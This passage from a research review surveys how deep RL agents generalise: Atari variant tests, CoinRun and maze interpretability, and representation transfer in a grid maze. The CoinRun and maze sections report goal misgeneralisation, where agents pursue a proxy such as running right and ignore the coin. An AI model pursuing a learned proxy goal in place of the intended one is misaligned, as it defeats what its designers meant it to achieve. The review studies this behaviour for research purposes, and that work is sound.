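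Each version of a game had its own expert agents, trained for 200 million steps. The experts from the default version were then tested on all the others, and their scores were expressed as a percentage of those of each version's own experts. The default experts often kept a substantial part of their skill, but the amount varied widely, and they usually scored far below the version's own experts.

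Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance to find out which changes mattered. It compares how much scores differ between groups of versions with how much they differ among agents tested on the same version. The ratio, F, is close to 1 if a change makes no difference. For zero-shot transfer in Freeway, F was 1,524 for the density of traffic, 212 for varying speeds and 16 for the difficulty switch.

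The analysis also tests for interactions, where the combined effect of several changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose faster bombs lower an agent's score by 200 points and moving shields lower it by 100. Without an interaction, both changes together would lower it by 300. Rusu and colleagues found significant interactions in all three games, so an agent's scores on single changes are a poor guide to its score on several at once.

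In Space Invaders, the wider cannon had the largest F value (319), followed by faster bombs (251) and invisible invaders (208). The wider cannon changes only a few pixels but makes the player easier to hit. The network may fail to recognise it, or may recognise it and still dodge by the old margin. Either failure would lose the same points, and the analysis can't distinguish them because it ranks changes to the game without examining the network. Wang and colleagues later measured properties of a Rainbow agent's representation across Atari modes.

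Fine-tuning for 10 million steps, a twentieth of the experts' training, beat both zero-shot transfer and 10 million steps from scratch in most versions. But the expert trained on the default game was often not the best starting point. Rusu and colleagues tested every expert on every version. Choosing at random among the three best sources for each version gave a median above 40 per cent of expert performance in all three games, and always did better than using the default expert.

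These percentages can overstate transfer. In "Timed Breakout", where the ball and bricks behave as usual but the screen displays the time instead of the score, default experts sometimes beat agents trained on that version, so part of their apparent success comes from those agents being weak. The percentages also count points that need no skill. In Freeway with changing speeds, repeating one action earned about a quarter of the score DQN reached after training on that version. Rusu and colleagues also kept the three best agents from each search over training settings, which probably narrows the spread within each version and would make F larger.

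### One change at a time in Amidar

Some mode switches change several things at once. In Freeway, for example, the heavy traffic is both denser and faster. For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the game Amidar so that they could alter one feature at a time. Players move along a grid of line segments, score the first time they visit each segment, and die if they touch any of five enemies.

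They divided the game's states by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy from the start. Off-policy states are those it would reach only by playing differently. Unreachable states are valid positions that no sequence of moves from the normal start could produce, such as a board with one segment filled in before the first move.

Witty and colleagues created off-policy states by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or by having it take over games that people or other agents had begun. They created unreachable states by removing enemies, shifting one enemy along its path, adding a segment, filling in up to four segments or moving the player's starting position. They then measured the agent's total reward and the difference between the reward its value function predicted and the reward it then earned.

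The agent, an improved DQN, did worst with filled segments and new starting positions. It mostly stood still and often finished the episode without covering any segments. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward by a factor of ten, even though this brought the board closer to completion. Its value estimates were roughly right in the ordinary game but always too high in off-policy and unreachable states.

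Witty and colleagues trained new agents on each altered game to check whether the alterations had simply made it harder. These agents earned 90 per cent of the baseline reward with random starting positions and 77 per cent with filled segments, so difficulty does not explain the collapse in those two cases. With enemies removed, even agents trained on that version earned only 14 per cent, so a low score there is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

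They also found that states where the agent failed badly produced last-layer activations far from those of its training states, and they interpret this as the agent not recognising the failure states. But the last layer directly precedes the action values, so the distance might reflect unusual value estimates even if earlier layers represented the filled segment correctly.

Agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice the baseline agent's reward in the unreachable states. In a second internal test, which used frozen transfer, Witty and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of all their agents and retrained the rest on a game where the enemies moved differently. The agents that had generalised better did not consistently do better here, so robust behaviour did not reliably come with a reusable encoder, although researchers often treat the two as the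 same achievement. They warn that the field needs more experiments and analysis "before claims of representation learning can be supported".

### Games made easier

Heavier traffic makes the game harder for any player, so newer tests simplify the game or change only its appearance. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) does this by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. In Freeway, setting the ten memory cells that hold the cars' colours to zero turns every car black. This change lowered a PPO agent's score from 31.4 to 24.6, while PPO agents trained with black cars scored 32.7.

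In Pong, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down. In the "lazy enemy" version, it stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. PPO agents trained on the normal game scored 16.0 there but −12.6 against the lazy enemy, on a scale from −21 to 21. Agents trained on the lazy enemy version reached 18.1, so the altered game is not hard to learn. The proposed explanation is that the agents trained on the normal game had learned to track the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball.

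One zero score in the same experiments has a different cause, a failure of exploration. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey and can score by punching monkeys on the way. With the monkeys and falling coconuts removed, PPO's score dropped from 1,838 points to 0, while human players' scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200. But PPO agents trained without the monkeys also scored 0. Removing the monkeys took away the rewards that PPO had learned to find, and it had never learned to reach the joey. Even a perfect representation of the screen would not have prevented this.

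*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to 17 games and six types of agent, most of them trained for 200 million frames. The table shows the scores in Pong and Breakout. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are refinements of DQN, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method that trains on many copies of a game at once.

| Agent | Pong | Pong, lazy enemy | Breakout | Breakout, red bricks | Breakout, red paddle and ball |
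|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 41 | 23 | 2 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 303 | 247 | 76 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 259 | 103 | 8 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 284 | 261 | 15 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the random-play score from each result and calculate the relative change:

change = [(altered score − random score on altered game) − (original score − random score on original game)] / |original score − random score on original game|

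If random play scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, PPO's change is (5 − 38) / 38, or −87 per cent. IMPALA held up best overall, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also tested on people.

More than 120 people took part, each practising one original game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing both versions. On average, they did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The human results make it unlikely that greater difficulty caused most of the agents' drops in performance, but they don't show what the agents had learned.

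PPO's collapse in Breakout has at least two possible causes. The encoder may no longer represent a ball of a different colour, or it may represent the ball in an unfamiliar pattern of activations to which the head responds wrongly. Similarly, in Pong, the encoder might omit the ball's position, or it might include it while the head relies on the paddle. Blüml and colleagues note that maps of which pixels influence an agent's choice highlight the ball and both paddles, so these maps do not show which explanation is correct.

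Some of the agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Changes of colour barely affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still reduced their scores by a large fraction. Failure to recognise objects in an image cannot explain these drops, because the agents received the positions directly. The problem must lie in how they use that information.

Visual detail still causes some of the difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) masked out everything in the image except the relevant objects. Their agents performed better on altered games, learned from less experience, and achieved similar or better scores on the original games.

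The newest test, from October 2026, uses games rewritten from scratch to run on graphics processors. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, trained PPO on 15 of them and found that most modifications lowered its score, including simplifications of the game and changes to graphics that did not affect gameplay. They caution that some modifications alter the objective or the best strategy, so a lower score is not always a failure to generalise. The suite leaves out the console's original mode switches, so its results cannot be compared with the earlier Freeway scores. It provides the position of every visible object along with the image, so an experimenter could train a probe to locate the ball in Pong.

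## Inside CoinRun agents: what they detect and what they pursue

When the ball in Breakout changed colour, researchers could not tell from the scores whether agents had stopped detecting it or were reacting to it wrongly. Answering such a question requires looking inside the network, as Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did for CoinRun in *Understanding RL Vision*. Like earlier researchers, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones, but they also examined what the networks had learned to detect.

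They developed their method on one strong agent, which trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps on freshly generated levels and failed about 1 level in 200. To make the network easier to study, they gave it only five convolutional layers. It had no memory, so each action depended on a single image. Two small squares in the corner of the image showed the character's horizontal and vertical speed.

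### Finding a coin detector

The method starts from the agent's value estimate, which in CoinRun reflects the probability of reaching the coin. Attribution divides this estimate among the activations of a chosen layer, showing which raised it and which lowered it. Hilton and colleagues used the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. Each channel is a grid that records where in the image some pattern appears.

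If A is the layer's activations and F is the rest of the network, the value estimate is F(A). A simple form of attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient of F, which measures how much the value would change if that activation changed slightly. This can go wrong when an effect has levelled off. Suppose a coin detector adds 1 to the value as its activation rises from 0 to 1, and higher activations add nothing more. If a coin drives the activation to 2, the gradient there is zero, so the method attributes none of the value to the coin, although the coin raised it by 1.

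Integrated gradients, the method that Hilton and colleagues chose, scales all the activations up from zero and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution = A × (average of ∇F(αA) as α goes from 0 to 1)

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the coin its full attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to F(A) − F(0), the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with the layer switched off.

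This still leaves thousands of numbers for every image. Hilton and colleagues computed attributions for a few thousand images from gameplay and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique that finds a few combinations of channels from which the attributions can be approximately rebuilt. Each combination is a "feature", and most were close to a single channel.

The last step is feature visualisation, which shows what each feature responds to. The usual approach starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until the feature responds strongly, but for this agent that produced only clouds of colour. The researchers instead searched images from gameplay for the patches that activated each feature most. One feature's patches showed coins, another's buzzsaws, and a third's enemies moving left.

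Such patches can miss some of what a feature responds to. When the researchers looked for the strongest response at each image position separately, they found that the coin feature also responded to the corner square that indicates that the character is running right at full speed. A feature labelled "coin" can therefore carry other information too.

### Removing a feature

The researchers used these labels to explain individual mistakes. In one failed level, an enemy briefly blocked the view of a buzzsaw, and the agent jumped into the buzzsaw because it had no memory. In another level, the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked like a coin. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often the labels are right.

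A stronger test was to remove a feature and see what the agent could no longer do. If v is the feature's direction in the space of channels, the edit multiplies the activations by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which subtracts whatever lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Hilton and colleagues built this into the weights of the next layer and ran each edited network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

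| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mainly increased collisions with the object that the label named, so these features affected the agent's actions. But neither edit made the agent completely blind to that object. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them. Removing the buzzsaw feature had only about two-fifths of that effect, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The researchers did not try removing the coin feature.

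### Ratings and the number of training levels

For the main experiment, Hilton and colleagues trained two networks on each number of levels and extracted eight features from each network. Two researchers, who were not told how many levels a network had trained on, judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table shows the average results of the two networks for each number of levels.

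| Training levels | Training levels completed (%) | New levels completed (%) | Features interpretable, researcher 1 (%) | Features interpretable, researcher 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 34 | 6 |
| 300 | 99.8 | 67.3 | 18 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 74.2 | 13 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 99.6 | 90.1 | 34 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 72 | 64 |
| 30,000 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 83 | 87 |
| 100,000 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 94 | 74 |

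The scores follow the same pattern as the 2019 CoinRun curves, and the researchers' analysis of the networks helps to explain why. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level and depended on irrelevant background objects, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps remained. The researchers could not have learned this from the score of 63 per cent on new levels alone.

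The ratings and the scores did not always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose by 11 points, but the average rating did not improve. Between 10,000 and 100,000 levels, success rose by less than 2 points, while the average rating rose from 68 to 84 per cent. Features may have kept changing after the scores had almost stopped rising, but the ratings are too noisy to establish this.

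Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis to explain the overall trend. It holds that a network usually develops interpretable features for an aspect of a game, such as its objects, if and only if that aspect varies enough in training. An agent trained on a few layouts can rely on accidental landmarks, but with thousands of layouts it has to detect hazards wherever they appear. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules of movement. This fits what the researchers found in the network, which had clear object detectors in its middle layer but memorised colour patterns below it and hard-to-read mixtures above it.

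The evidence for the hypothesis is weak, mainly because it depends on human judgement. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The raters could also infer from a smooth value curve that an agent had trained on few levels, so the ratings were not fully blind. They stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. Hilton and colleagues call their results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

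More training levels improved both the scores and the ratings, so the experiment also cannot show whether interpretable features help an agent generalise. Researchers could keep the number of levels fixed, use regularisation to change how well agents generalise, and check whether the ratings change too. No one appears to have tested the hypothesis directly in reinforcement learning since.

### The agent that runs past the coin

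An agent can have a clear coin detector without trying to reach the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

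Since an agent can run into a coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would reach the end without the coin (a goal failure) if the coin were invisible. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin had a little influence on them. A trained agent's narrow lead over the script that only moves right and jumps at random also suggests a small influence.

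They also trained agents with the coin moved in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal failures, to roughly a third by one reader's estimate from the plotted rates, and moving it more often reduced them further. This is surprising because an agent that runs for the wall loses so little reward. If it misses 45 per cent of moved coins, and only 2 per cent of coins move, it loses 0.9 per cent of the available reward.

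Such a small loss may not always be enough to change what an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained on randomised grid worlds to maximise average return, the usual aim, could still pursue the wrong goal. It proposes minimising the largest regret on any level instead, where regret is the best achievable return minus the agent's return. An agent then cannot make up for failing on a few unusual levels by doing well on the common ones. Regret-based training methods were more robust in the experiments, although they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

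### Why ordinary held-out levels miss the problem

In the original training levels, an agent that reaches the wall also reaches the coin. The same is true of held-out levels from the same generator. For any policy, then,

average return for reaching the coin = average return for reaching the wall

on both sets of levels. An agent that seeks the wall can have a perfect score and a train-test gap of zero, and testing it on a million more levels would not change that.

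Overfitting behaves differently, because a memorised route stops working when the layout changes. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent in fact needs varied training before this kind of goal failure can occur, because otherwise it would not be competent enough in new situations to pursue any goal. Their formal definition separates the two kinds of failure by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ:

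p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed policies d

The first formula gives the probability of the path if the agent is seeking some goal, and the second gives it if the agent is mechanically following a rule. The weights η are how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward on the new levels but the first probability is, on average, higher than the second.

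In a small grid world, they applied this test to paths generated by simple scripts. Paths to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent. The probability was 0.07 for paths from a script that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers relied on watching where agents went.

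### One encoder, two different goals

"The end of the level" could mean the end wall or as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by making the wall permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, which fits a goal of moving right better than a goal of reaching the wall.

The critic, which estimates values, had instead learned to give much higher estimates at the end of a level. The researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the character reached the wall, but the actor kept moving right.

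The actor and critic in these agents share one convolutional encoder. From the same representation, the critic assigned high value to the wall while the actor moved the agent right, so measuring the encoder alone could not have shown which goal the agent would pursue. Attribution based on the value estimate explains the critic, which does not choose the actions.

The researchers also tested the published network from *Understanding RL Vision*, which has the coin feature, on levels with a moved coin. This agent also ignored the coin unless it ran into it. Attribution had shown that the coin raised the value estimate on ordinary levels. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the altered levels with an agent of their own, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. The detector might have responded less to a coin away from the wall, or later layers might have given its response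 less weight.

Hilton and colleagues had already noticed that a network can divide the credit between coins and long walls in many ways, because both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. These two splits give the same estimates on every ordinary level and differ only when the coin is placed elsewhere.

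*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, includes the question of whether a researcher could have predicted the failure from the network before moving the coin. This is easier to answer when the policy is readable. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the policy is a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that a person can follow. One agent solved a grid task in which the goal and the lava never moved, but its tree showed that it had not learned to seek the goal in general. Training on randomised layouts fixed this, and the new tree was still readable.

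### Looking for the cheese in a maze agent

The most detailed search for a goal inside a network used a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent controlled a mouse and earned a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese always lay in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

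Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese branched off from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the branching point to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent's choice therefore depended partly on the layout, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby.

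They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. In 11 of the channels, the strongest activations moved with the cheese. This suggests the agent can still detect cheese outside the training area, so failing to see it is not a good general explanation for why the agent heads to the corner.

To test whether the channels affected the agent's actions, Mini and colleagues copied the channels' activations from one maze into the network while it was processing another. If the channels mainly carry the cheese's position, this should change the agent's actions only when the cheese is in a different place in the two mazes. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most probable action at the branching point in 40 per cent of cases when the positions differed and in 11 per cent when they were the same, so the channels also carry some other information.

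The researchers could often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, the one at the corresponding grid position, to +5.5. They measured this with a score based on the probabilities of the actions along the direct path to each square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, which implies that the agent also uses cheese detectors outside these channels.

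Another method combined two runs of the network. The researchers recorded the layer's activations for a maze with the cheese and for the same maze without it. The difference is the "cheese vector", which they added back in some multiple α:

new activations = old activations + α × (activations with cheese − activations without cheese)

Setting α to −1 made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but setting it to +1 did not make it more likely. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. If the vectors measured how strongly the agent pursued each target, adding and subtracting them should both have worked. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may have changed what the agent detected without changing its goals.

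An agent can use the same channels for several targets instead of dedicating channels to each. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a University of Cape Town master's thesis, describes an agent trained on Heist, where the player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order. The same channels responded to every key, but their average activation differed between keys. In a maze with no locks, the agent took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94 per cent of the time, and it could still navigate the maze.

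The thesis also reports on probes trained to read the agent's current target from each layer. Accuracy was 99.3 per cent in one of the later convolutional layers but only 20.0 per cent in the first, about what guessing would give. Yet single channels in the first layer detected the blue key with over 90 per cent accuracy. A probe's failure on a whole layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks information about the objects.

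Edits of this kind can also force a network into states that never occur in normal play. When the researcher edited single positions in the Heist network, most successful changes needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Setting activations to zero in parts of the maze kept them within the normal range, and the agent then avoided those parts every time. Most of these results come from one saved version of one network.

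### Predicting preferences from training history

Moving the coin and making the wall permeable revealed a lot about CoinRun agents without any analysis of their features. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, took this behavioural approach much further. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout training, and others switched to a second goal halfway. Some mazes also contained a distractor that gave no reward.

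They then gave each agent a choice between two objects. With 4 colours and 6 shapes there are 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. To check whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave every object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. When near-ties were excluded, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly consistent, even though nothing in training had required this. But this method can predict an agent's choices only after someone has trained the agent and tested it on other pairs.

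Predicting them from training history alone is harder. For this, Brown and Young built a small model of how preferences form. An object is a list φ of ten ones and zeros, one for each colour and shape. Ten numbers, w, stand for what the agent has learned so far, and a matrix S describes how quickly it learns each feature and how learning one affects the others. The object's value is φ·Sw. Training on a goal φ without a distractor raises that goal's value towards a ceiling of 1/τ, and changes w by approximately

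[(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

Other objects gain value to the extent that they share features with the goal. With the fitted numbers and all values starting from zero, training on a red cross gives the red cross a value of 1.43, a black cross 0.99 and a red diamond 0.42. The model predicts that an agent choosing between the black cross and the red diamond will pick the black cross about 64 per cent of the time, because the agent learns the cross shape faster than the colour red.

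The model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all the agents. It identified the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs when it also accounted for episodes in which the agent reached neither object, and in 79.03 per cent when the comparison covered only the two objects. On the second measure, a version given only the last training stage scored 71.69 per cent, so the earlier stage clearly mattered. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that wasn't given the order scored 78.58 per cent.

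Brown and Young measured these accuracies on the same agents they used to fit the model. They also tested the model on other agents, measuring how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones. The average error was 0.153, almost the same as the 0.151 on the fitted data and well below the 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. A model fitted only on agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two goals better than chance.

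Once fitted, the model can predict another agent's preferences from only a description of its training, which makes it a serious alternative to looking inside the network. Copying activations requires a trained network and works on one agent at a time. The model does not show whether an agent that ignores an object has failed to detect it, but a designer who only wants to know where the agent will go may not need to know this.

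The behavioural model depends on a list of features that its designers choose in advance. In CoinRun, it could have predicted a preference for the wall only if someone had listed the wall as a possible goal. Brown and Young also used one type of network, one training method and one random seed per agent, so the fitted numbers may not apply elsewhere. Their agents generally followed shape more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in another maze experiment. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

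## One maze, 173 goals: six properties of a representation and transfer

The studies of CoinRun and maze agents looked closely at a few networks, and people had to judge what many of the features meant. Researchers need to compare many networks using the same measures to find out whether some general property makes a representation useful for new tasks. Wang and colleagues trained 150 representations, measured six properties of each, and compared these measurements with how well each representation transferred.

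### Two stages of training

The environment is a 15 by 15 maze with 173 open cells. The agent starts each episode in a random cell, moves one cell at a time and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal within 100 steps. It observes a small colour image that shows the agent's position but not the goal's, so it has to learn the goal's location from rewards.

A DQN agent first learns to reach one fixed goal. Once it has succeeded in 100 consecutive episodes, the researchers save its encoder, which has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They then test the encoder by frozen transfer, training a separate new head for 100,000 steps on each of the 173 goal cells, including the original goal.

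The walls and moves are the same for every goal, so an encoder that recorded the agent's exact position would suit them all. But training on one goal doesn't require that much detail. Two cells may be equally far from the original goal and have the same best move, so the agent can treat them alike. If the new goal lies between them, the head has to distinguish them, but a specialised encoder may have given them nearly identical representations.

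Every 10,000 steps, the researchers recorded the average return over the last 100 episodes. The transfer score is the sum of these averages and can reach about 10. Both faster learning and a better final policy raise it.

They ranked the goals by similarity to the original goal. For each goal, they worked out the best policy and how often it visits each cell from each starting point. Two goals count as similar if their best routes pass through many of the same cells. This measure accounts for walls, which straight-line distance would ignore.

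The main baseline is a network that learns the new goal from scratch. A second uses a frozen encoder with random weights, to check that the first stage taught the encoder something, and a third feeds the image straight into the head. The second and third were not competitive.

### Thirty kinds of agent

Wang and colleagues varied the last step of the encoder, the activation function, to obtain representations with different properties. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, the representation had 32 features.

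The alternative, fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), turns each of the 32 numbers into 20 outputs. It divides the range from −2 to 2 into 20 bins, and the bin that contains the number outputs 1. An input of 0.25, for example, falls in the bin from 0.2 to 0.4. The neighbouring bins output 0.95 and 0.85, because the input lies 0.05 and 0.15 outside them, and the other 17 output zero. *Fuzzy Tiling Activations* (2019) explains that the bin edges are blurred in this way because, with sharp edges, a small change in the input would almost never change the output, so training would have no gradient to follow.

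FTA therefore produces 640 features, of which about 85 per cent are zero whatever the network has learned. The encoder needs no extra weights, but the head does because it has more inputs. To check whether size alone made a difference, the researchers also tested a ReLU encoder with 640 features.

They also varied the auxiliary task, an extra prediction that the network learns alongside the main task in the first stage. Errors on this task also change the encoder's weights, which can make the encoder keep information that the main task doesn't need.

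| Auxiliary task | What the network also learns |
|---|---|
| Input reconstruction | To rebuild the image from the representation |
| Next state | To predict the next representation |
| Successor features | To predict the discounted sum of future representations |
| Reward | To predict the next reward |
| Position | To predict the agent's coordinates |
| One virtual goal | Action values for a goal at the centre |
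| Five virtual goals | Action values for goals at the centre and four corners |
| Augmented temporal contrast (ATC) | To match randomly shifted images from nearby moments |

Combining each of the three encoders with one of eight auxiliary tasks, or with none, gives 27 kinds of agent. Three more settings of FTA without an auxiliary task bring the total to 30. Five runs of each gave 150 representations, and testing them all on 173 goals gave 25,950 combinations of representation and goal.

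### Near goals and far goals

Many ReLU encoders transferred very well to goals near the original one and outperformed FTA encoders on the most similar goals. On distant goals they did much worse than learning from scratch, and almost as badly as a head that received the raw image. The large ReLU encoders followed the same pattern. Almost all FTA encoders beat an FTA network trained from scratch and did about as well on distant goals as on near ones.

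The choice of goals can change the conclusion of any transfer test. Here, testing only a few nearby goals would have suggested that ReLU encoders learn reusable features, while testing only distant goals would have suggested the opposite.

Wang and colleagues conclude that no auxiliary task made ReLU encoders transfer to the less similar goals. Miahi, one of the paper's co-authors, covers largely the same experiments in the thesis *Feature Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) but names two exceptions, ATC and the five virtual goals. The virtual goals are a special case because they gave the encoder practice with goals in distant corners of the maze. ATC's success depended on its random shifting of images, and a ReLU network with the shifting alone did about as well.

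The effect of an auxiliary task also depended on the encoder. Predicting successor features gave some of the best FTA encoders and some of the worst small ReLU ones. Miahi suggests that 32 ReLU features are too few for such a complex prediction, so the extra training acts mostly as noise. With 640 ReLU features, the same task did no harm.

### Linear heads

The results so far come from a head with two hidden layers of 64 units. Wang and colleagues also tried a linear head, which outputs a weighted sum of the features. The table gives Miahi's figures for the average score over all goals, divided by the score of a network trained from scratch with the same activation and type of head. A figure above 1 means successful transfer. The best auxiliary task was the five virtual goals with ReLU and successor features with FTA.

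| Encoder | Non-linear head, no auxiliary task | Non-linear head, best auxiliary task | Linear head, no auxiliary task | Linear head, best auxiliary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.88 | 1.26 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| FTA | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 1.19 |

With a linear head, the ReLU encoders did far worse than learning from scratch. Wang and colleagues say that no encoder transferred with a linear head, but Miahi limits the claim to ReLU. The results support the narrower claim, because the best FTA encoder scored 1.19 times as much as an FTA network trained from scratch with a linear head. However, that FTA network scored only 5.92, compared with 8.29 for its ReLU equivalent. The best FTA encoder therefore scored about 7.0, still below the ReLU network trained from scratch.

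ReLU networks trained from scratch did better with a linear head than with the non-linear one (8.29 compared with 7.63), so a linear head is not a handicap in itself. When the encoder can change, it can learn features that suit a linear head, but a frozen encoder keeps the features it learned for the old goal. Those features may contain the information the new goal needs in a form that a linear head can't use. *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (2023) reports a similar result in other environments, where transfer sometimes failed even though the frozen representation contained enough information.

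By the same arithmetic, the best ReLU encoder scored about 9.6 with a non-linear head and the best FTA encoder about 9.3. FTA's advantage was that it worked with nearly every auxiliary task, while ReLU needed the right one.

### Six properties and their formulas

Scores do not explain these differences, so Wang and colleagues measured six properties of each representation on 1,000 transitions from a randomly moving agent. A transition consists of an observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. In the formulas below, φᵢ is the representation of observation i, and Vᵢ is the agent's highest action value for that observation. All six measures are scaled so that a higher value means more of the property.

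**Complexity reduction** measures how much of the work the encoder has already done for the head. If a small change in the features can mean a large change in value, the head has to learn a steep, complicated function. The measure starts from the average slope over all pairs of observations:

L = average of |Vᵢ − Vⱼ| / ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖

complexity reduction = 1 − L / L_max

Here ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖ is the distance between two representations, and L_max is the largest average slope of any representation in the study at any point in training. The theory behind the measure uses the steepest slope instead of the average. Wang and colleagues chose the average partly because it correlated better with transfer, which makes the correlation they later report less surprising.

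**Dynamics awareness** is high if observations one step apart have similar representations and unrelated observations do not:

dynamics awareness = (D_random − D_next) / D_random

D_next is the average distance from an observation's representation to that of the next observation, and D_random is the average distance to that of a randomly chosen observation. If D_next is 0.5 and D_random is 2.0, dynamics awareness is 0.75.

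**Diversity** is high if the encoder separates observations even when they have similar values:

diversity = 1 − average of min(v / (s + 0.01), 1)

For each pair of observations, v is the difference in value and s is the distance between representations, each divided by its maximum over all pairs. A specialised encoder, which gives similar representations to observations with similar values, scores low.

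**Orthogonality** measures how little the representations of different observations overlap:

orthogonality = 1 − average of |φᵢ·φⱼ| / (‖φᵢ‖ ‖φⱼ‖)

The fraction is 0 when two representations are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. If two observations have representations at right angles, learning about one does not change a linear head's estimate for the other.

**Sparsity** is the share of features that are exactly zero, averaged over observations.

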